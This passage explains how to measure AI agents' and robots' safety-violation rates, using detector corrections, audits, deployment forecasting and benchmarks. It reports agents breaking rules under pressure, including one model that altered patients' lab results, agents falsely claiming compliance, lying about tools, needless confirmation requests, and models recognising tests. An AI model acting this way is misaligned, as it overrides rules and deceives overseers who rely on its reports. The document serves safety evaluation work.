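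The zero also covers only the training of the task policy. The researchers had already trained the fallback policy and the critic by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The filter therefore moves the dangerous learning into a simulator, and it also needs one at every step of operation.

### Allowing for the simulator's errors

SPiDR, a method from As and colleagues, trains a policy entirely in simulation but accounts for the difference from reality by raising the cost where the simulator may be wrong. It builds on domain randomization, a common technique that trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different physical properties such as friction.

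They prove that, for any policy,

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ·L/(1 − γ) × average prediction error.

The prediction error is the distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, averaged over random outcomes and over the states the policy visits in simulation. L is the maximum change in expected future cost per unit of distance. Both costs are discounted by γ.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the simulator's predictions are off by one millimetre on average, and moving the robot ten centimetres changes its future cost by at most 1. L is then 10 per metre, and the last term is 99 × 10 × 0.001, or about 1. To meet a real limit of 25, the policy needs a simulated cost of at most 24. Near a staircase, one centimetre could separate a safe stop from a fall that leaves the robot in violation at every later step, with a discounted cost of 100. L is then 10,000 per metre and the last term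 is 990. The bound is then uninformative, because the discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway.

The developers can't calculate the prediction error without data from the real robot. SPiDR instead runs the same action in several versions of the simulator and measures how much the predicted next states vary. During training, it uses

simulated cost + λ × variance of the predictions.

The developers choose the constant λ. If the versions differ in how well the wheels grip, they give similar predictions for a slow, straight drive and different ones for a fast turn. The policy therefore learns to avoid fast turns when their cost is uncertain, even if they would be safe in reality.

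The main theorem guarantees that a policy that solves this stricter problem also meets the cost limit in the real environment, if λ is large enough and the real environment is close enough to the simulated ones. If every simulated floor is dry, all the versions may give similar but wrong predictions of how quickly the robot can stop on a wet floor. The penalty is then close to zero on the wet floor, where the robot needs it.

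As and colleagues report that SPiDR met its safety constraints on two physical robot platforms without real-world training, and met them consistently in several simulated benchmarks. Ordinary domain randomization often failed to meet them. The constraints are again limits on expected discounted cost.

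## Counting violations in real use

Once an agent is in use, its record covers real tasks and real people, so the hospital no longer has to guess the mix of wards or rely on a simulator. But nobody can watch a million deliveries as closely as a test, so the record contains only the violations flagged by detectors such as contact sensors, complaint forms or a language model that reads the logs. The reported rate can therefore be far from the true rate, even though a million deliveries leave very little random error.

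### Correcting for the detector's errors

Let p be the true share of deliveries that contain a violation. The detector flags a share s of these deliveries (its sensitivity) and a share f of the acceptable ones (its false-positive rate, which is 1 minus its specificity). The reported rate is then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

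If 0.1% of deliveries contain a violation, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 0.19% of deliveries, almost twice the true rate. Out of a million deliveries, it flags 900 of the 1,000 that contain a violation and 999 of the 999,000 that don't, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. The correction turns 0.19% back into 0.1%, but only if the hospital knows s and f. The table shows the result when the hospital assumes other values.

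| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.100% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.113% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.156% |
| 90% | 0.15% | 0.044% |
| 90% | 0.2% | −0.011% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by more than half, while an error of 10 percentage points in the sensitivity changes it by about an eighth.

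In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure what share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, goes to content that breaks the platform's rules. They use a language model to label a random sample each day. Because false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare, they write the model's instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while still catching enough violations. They normally publish the uncorrected rate, but they correct it when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate, or when the model's disagreement with human reviewers is nearly as large as the smallest change they want to detect.

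They estimate s and f by having people check a random part of the same daily sample. Examples chosen for convenience could give the wrong values, for instance if widely viewed content is harder to judge. For an agent, the values must also be recent, because training against a cost model can remove the violations the model detects and leave the ones it misses.

### A gate that flagged nothing

The correction can't work if the detector never flags anything. With q = 0, the formula gives −f/(s − f), which is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

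*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders by conversation. An automatic release gate decides whether the agent passes each test conversation. The gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The conversations came from a test generator, not from real customers. Across several batches, the agent's faults included placing an order without a clear confirmation and adding items to the cart that the customer hadn't asked for. The 23 defects don't mean that 23% of conversations went wrong, because the review counted distinct defects, not conversations with defects.

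In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged them wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form only had categories for the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or the cart, it filed 113 under the brand's voice. The gate didn't use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a rule written in code.

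The reported rate of zero therefore resulted from how the developers had connected the gate. Before publishing such a rate, a company can check for this fault by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the whole system flags.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged runs

An audit can estimate the number of violations without values of s and f from elsewhere. Reviewers check separate random samples of flagged and unflagged runs, then estimate the violations in each group. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 runs. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged runs and find that half contain a real violation. They also check 3,000 unflagged runs and find no violations.

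| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 3,000 |
| Violations found | 100 | 0 |
| Estimated violations in the group | 1,000 | 0 |
| Upper bound on violations in the group | 1,143 | 1,226 |

We estimate 1,000 violations in a million runs, or 0.1%. The upper bounds for the flagged and unflagged groups each have at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so we can add them to get a 95% upper confidence bound of 2,369 violations, or 0.24%. The unflagged group accounts for 1,226 of the 1,369 violations between the estimate and the bound, so auditing every flagged run would lower the bound only slightly. To bring the unflagged group's bound down to 100 violations, reviewers would need to audit about 37,000 unflagged runs and find no violations.

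The same audit leaves the detector's sensitivity almost unknown. Sensitivity is 100% if the unflagged runs contain no violations, but only 45% if they contain 1,226. If the audit had found a single violation in its 3,000 runs, that violation would have represented about 333 runs and raised the estimated rate from 0.1% to 0.13%.

Reviewers can use their time better by checking suspicious runs more often and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. Dobi and colleagues select content for labelling based on its number of views and a risk score, giving every item some chance of selection. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in their samples as in samples chosen by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, while very strong use made the interval 2.9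 times as wide as it was with moderate use.

Reviewers also miss violations. If a reviewer catches a share h of them, the number n of clean audits needed to rule out a rate p at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − h·p)ⁿ = 0.05.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for audits of test records. Ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 clean records with a perfect reviewer, about 75 with people who catch 80% of the problems, and about 120 with an automatic scanner that catches 50%. In the million-run audit, if reviewers caught 80% of violations, the bound for the unflagged group would rise from 1,226 to about 1,530.

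Small audits of unflagged runs can make a judge look more accurate than the evidence supports. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 simulated hacking assignments. The agent could obtain the answer only by breaking the client's limits, so a correct answer proved a violation. Agents gave correct answers in 227 of 1,440 runs. A language model judged the other runs and flagged 331.

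An expert audited 50 of the judge's flagged runs and 50 of its unflagged ones, and found 36 violations in the first group and none in the second. The researchers therefore took the judge's sensitivity to be 100% and its specificity to be 90.5%. Correcting for these rates lowered the estimated violation rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 30% to 22.6%. But if the audited runs are a random sample, finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with violations in up to 5.8% of the 882 unflagged runs, or about 51. At that upper limit, the judge's sensitivity would be about 82%. The published intervals allow for uncertainty in the audit, so they are more informative than the single figure of 100%.

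### Two incomplete records of one robot

A physical robot often leaves two records of its violations. The hospital robot's contact sensor might log 40 collisions in a month while staff report 30, with 12 collisions in both records. The staff reported 12 of the 40 that the sensor logged, or 30%. If they report the same share of all collisions, their 30 reports imply a total of

40 × 30/12 = 100.

The two records together contain only 58 separate collisions, so 42 are missing from both.

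This calculation assumes that there are no false reports, that staff can match collisions across the two records correctly, and that appearing in one record makes a collision neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. The last assumption is often wrong. A hard collision is more likely both to trigger the sensor and to upset someone enough to report it, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If staff don't report collisions that the robot has already logged, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Both records may also miss some collisions, such as when the robot clips the heels of a patient who never complains.

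User complaints alone are an even weaker basis for estimating a violation rate. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their measured rates and confirmed user reports. Careful reviewers also disagree, even when they have complete records. When two people independently checked 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. Most of the disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

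### Forecasting a new model's rate from old conversations

Records from one version of an agent can help developers forecast the violation rate of the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
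2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Use a language model with fixed instructions to grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violence, and nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they improved the simulation after release but finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They later corrected some errors in the comparison figures. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2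 were retrospective.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three new releases, rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 right. Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

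The simulation was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, and a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

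The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

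In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast was for a large fall to 1.7, but the rate tripled, which made the forecast 21 times too low.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from its own deployment. These conversations had the right mix of users and requests, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. The researchers then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users wrote. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment caused the most extreme errors.

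A change in users mainly affects how often each situation arises. If requests for arithmetic rose from 10% to 15% of conversations, the rate of calculator hacking might rise by half. But if the simulated browser behaved differently from the real one, the model might hardly ever misuse the simulated one, and the forecast could fall almost to zero. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a simpler fault, that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve real users. They have since fixed this.

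Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on files, websites and other services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the harm that the forecast is supposed to prevent. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. They gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to pick the real record from pairs containing one real and one simulated record. It chose the simulated record in 11.6% of pairs when the imitating model lacked these aids and in 49.5% when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%.

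Models can often recognise conventional tests and may behave differently when they do, but replay is harder to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests. Outsiders can also use replay with public conversations, although less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent records.

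The same grader produces both the forecast rate and the rate measured in real use, so comparing them doesn't show whether either matches the true rate. If the grader misses half the violations in both sets of replies, a forecast that exactly matches the measured rate is still half the true rate. False positives can also inflate the reported rate. GPT-5.4's reported rate for unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, and a grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 50,000 would account for 2 of those 3.7.

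The method also can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A violation that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 replies.

### Rates under chosen pressure

Benchmarks for agents often report much higher violation rates, because their designers choose situations in which breaking a rule helps the agent succeed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicts with the rules. In one task, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients so they would qualify.

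A panel of language models judged runs from 12 models and found violations in between 0% and 62.8% of each model's runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had none in 80 runs. Because those runs included two versions of each task, the researchers treat them as 40 independent trials and give an upper bound of 8.81% on its violation rate.

The choice of tasks strongly affects these rates. Two tasks required an agent to check the same kind of statistical result, one for a journal article and the other for a grant application. The violation rate was 66.7% for the article and 4.5% for the application. A benchmark with more tasks like the second would make the same models look safer. Li and colleagues state that their results can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen in deployment.

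*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's instructions also affect how often it breaks rules. In its 97 simulated office scenarios, the agent cannot finish the job without breaking a rule. Sometimes the user states the rule, and sometimes it appears only in an internal document. In some runs, the agent is also told to keep going until the job is done, and is reminded up to six times if it stops. A program checks whether the agent changed something it had to leave alone. The table gives average violation rates for 12 models.

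| Where the rule appears | Ordinary run | Run with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In runs with pressure to finish, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in the agent's search results or other tool output, so ignorance of the rule explains very few of them.

To apply a benchmark rate to real use, a company also needs to know how often such conflicts arise. If one task in 500 has a conflict and the agent breaks the rule in 43.6% of those tasks, conflicts lead to violations in 0.09% of all tasks. If one task in 20 has a conflict, the figure is 2.2%. The company can use real records to find the share of tasks with a conflict, provided it can recognise conflicts that the agent handled correctly.

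Caldwell and colleagues interpret their rates of 13% to 66% as an upper bound on violations when the agent also has a permitted way to reach the same goal. That is reasonable for assignments like theirs, but the bound doesn't cover other kinds of work, where the agent may break a rule by mistake and without pressure.

Benchmarks can also show how well a possible detector works. Many companies rely on the agent's own account of what it did to detect violations. Lee and colleagues examined 178 reports that followed violations, all from cases where the agent broke the rule only under pressure to finish. The agent admitted the violation in only 67 of the reports and falsely claimed to have followed the rule in 60. A detector that relied on admissions would have a sensitivity of 38% on this sample.

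### Violations that surface late

A recent period can look safer than it was because staff haven't yet discovered all its violations. Suppose a fleet of robots commits ten violations every month, and staff discover five in the same month, three the next month and two the month after. At the end of June, the log contains ten violations for April, eight for May and five for June, so the rate appears to have halved even though it stayed at ten a month.

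If earlier records show how long discovery usually takes, the hospital can divide each count by the share it expects to have found by now:

10/1 = 10, 8/0.8 = 10, 5/0.5 = 10.

Delays in discovery also weaken the evidence from a record with no known violations. If the fleet makes 100,000 deliveries a month and staff have discovered no violations in three months, the usual bound is 3/300,000, or one in 100,000. But the June deliveries should count at only 50% and the May deliveries at only 80%, which reduces the effective exposure to 230,000 deliveries and raises the bound to about one in 77,000.

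These corrections fail if violations start to take longer to discover or if some are never discovered. Both are likely when an agent reports that it followed the rules. A search prompted by one incident can also uncover older violations, as could happen when the UK institute re-examines evaluations from before its 122 runs. The hospital should therefore file each violation under the date it happened, record when it was discovered, and revise its published rates. Dobi and colleagues similarly recalculate their figures for past days when they confirm that their labelling model was biased.

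### Monitoring while conditions change

A hospital that monitors its robots will want an updated bound every day. As in release tests, an ordinary 95% bound isn't valid under repeated checks. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds with at least a 95% chance that all of them are correct, however long the monitoring lasts.

We can build one from the running scores used to stop a release test early. To test a possible rate p against another rate r, the hospital multiplies the score by (1 − r)/(1 − p) after each clean delivery and by r/p after each violation. Since the hospital doesn't know which r to choose, it averages the scores over every r from 0 to 1. Averaging preserves the 5% limit on error, so the hospital can reject any p whose average score reaches 20.

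After n clean deliveries, the average score is

1/((n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ).

Setting this equal to 20 gives the upper bound

p = 1 − (20(n + 1))^(−1/n).

After 1,000 deliveries without a violation, the bound is 0.99%, compared with 0.30% for a test whose length the hospital fixed in advance. After 10,000, the bounds are 0.12% and 0.03%. Giving more weight to low values of r would tighten the bound, but the hospital has to choose the weights before monitoring begins.

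Like the release-test formulas, this method assumes that deliveries are independent. It also assumes that the violation rate is constant, but a software update can change it. Suppose the robots have ten violations in 100,000 deliveries, a rate of 0.01%, and an update then raises the rate to 0.1%. The next 10,000 deliveries would add about ten violations, but the overall rate would be only 20/110,000, or 0.018%. The hospital should start a new count after each update and also track the rate over a recent period.

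A separate score can raise an alarm sooner. To detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, the hospital resets the score to 1 after the update, then multiplies it by 10 for each violation and by about 0.9991 for each clean delivery. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. Two violations in the first 1,790 or so deliveries after the update are enough to trigger it. The chance of seeing that many is 53% at the new rate, but only 1.4% if the rate is still 0.01%. If the rate never rises, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring continues.

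Rates can also change without an update to the agent. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the reported rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to OpenAI's standing instructions to the model may explain part of this variation. The researchers conclude that forecasts should probably use the most recent conversations available.

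At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compare weekly averages to reduce the effect of daily noise. If the daily margin of error is 10% of the rate, they have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting change of about 7.6% between two weeks. In practice, daily variation comes mostly from the labelling model's decisions and from changes in the kind of content people see, so a larger sample may not help.

A change in the detector can look like a change in the agent. When an alarm goes off, Dobi and colleagues label the same content again and send the items that most influenced the result to experts. They also keep the labelling model at a fixed version where possible, and check it against people's judgements after an update. A hospital that installs a more sensitive contact sensor should run the old and new sensors together for a while. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a rise in the reported rate comes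 from more collisions or better detection.

### What a published rate should state

A reader should be able to recalculate a published violation rate and judge whether it applies elsewhere. The table shows what the hospital robot's manufacturer might publish, using the figures from the million-run audit.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Any contact with a person, counted once per delivery |
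| Agent | Software version 4.2, with its action filter on |
| Exposure | All 1,000,000 deliveries at 12 hospitals, March to May |
| Conditions | Deliveries and violations listed by ward and by hospital |
| Detector | Contact sensor, same model throughout |
| Reported rate | 2,000 flagged deliveries, or 0.2% |
| Audit of flagged deliveries | 100 violations in a random sample of 200 |
| Audit of unflagged deliveries | None in a random sample of 3,000 |
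| Estimated true rate | 0.1%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.24% |
| Errors left out of the bound | Violations that the reviewers missed |
| Discovery date | Includes violations discovered by 31 August |
| Limit set in training | 0.05 expected contacts per delivery, in a simulator |

As in a release test, the manufacturer should choose the period and the definition of a violation before it sees the counts. It should also include hospitals that stopped using the robots, because some may have stopped after an accident. If there are enough deliveries and audits in each ward, a hospital can reweight the rate to match its own mix of wards.
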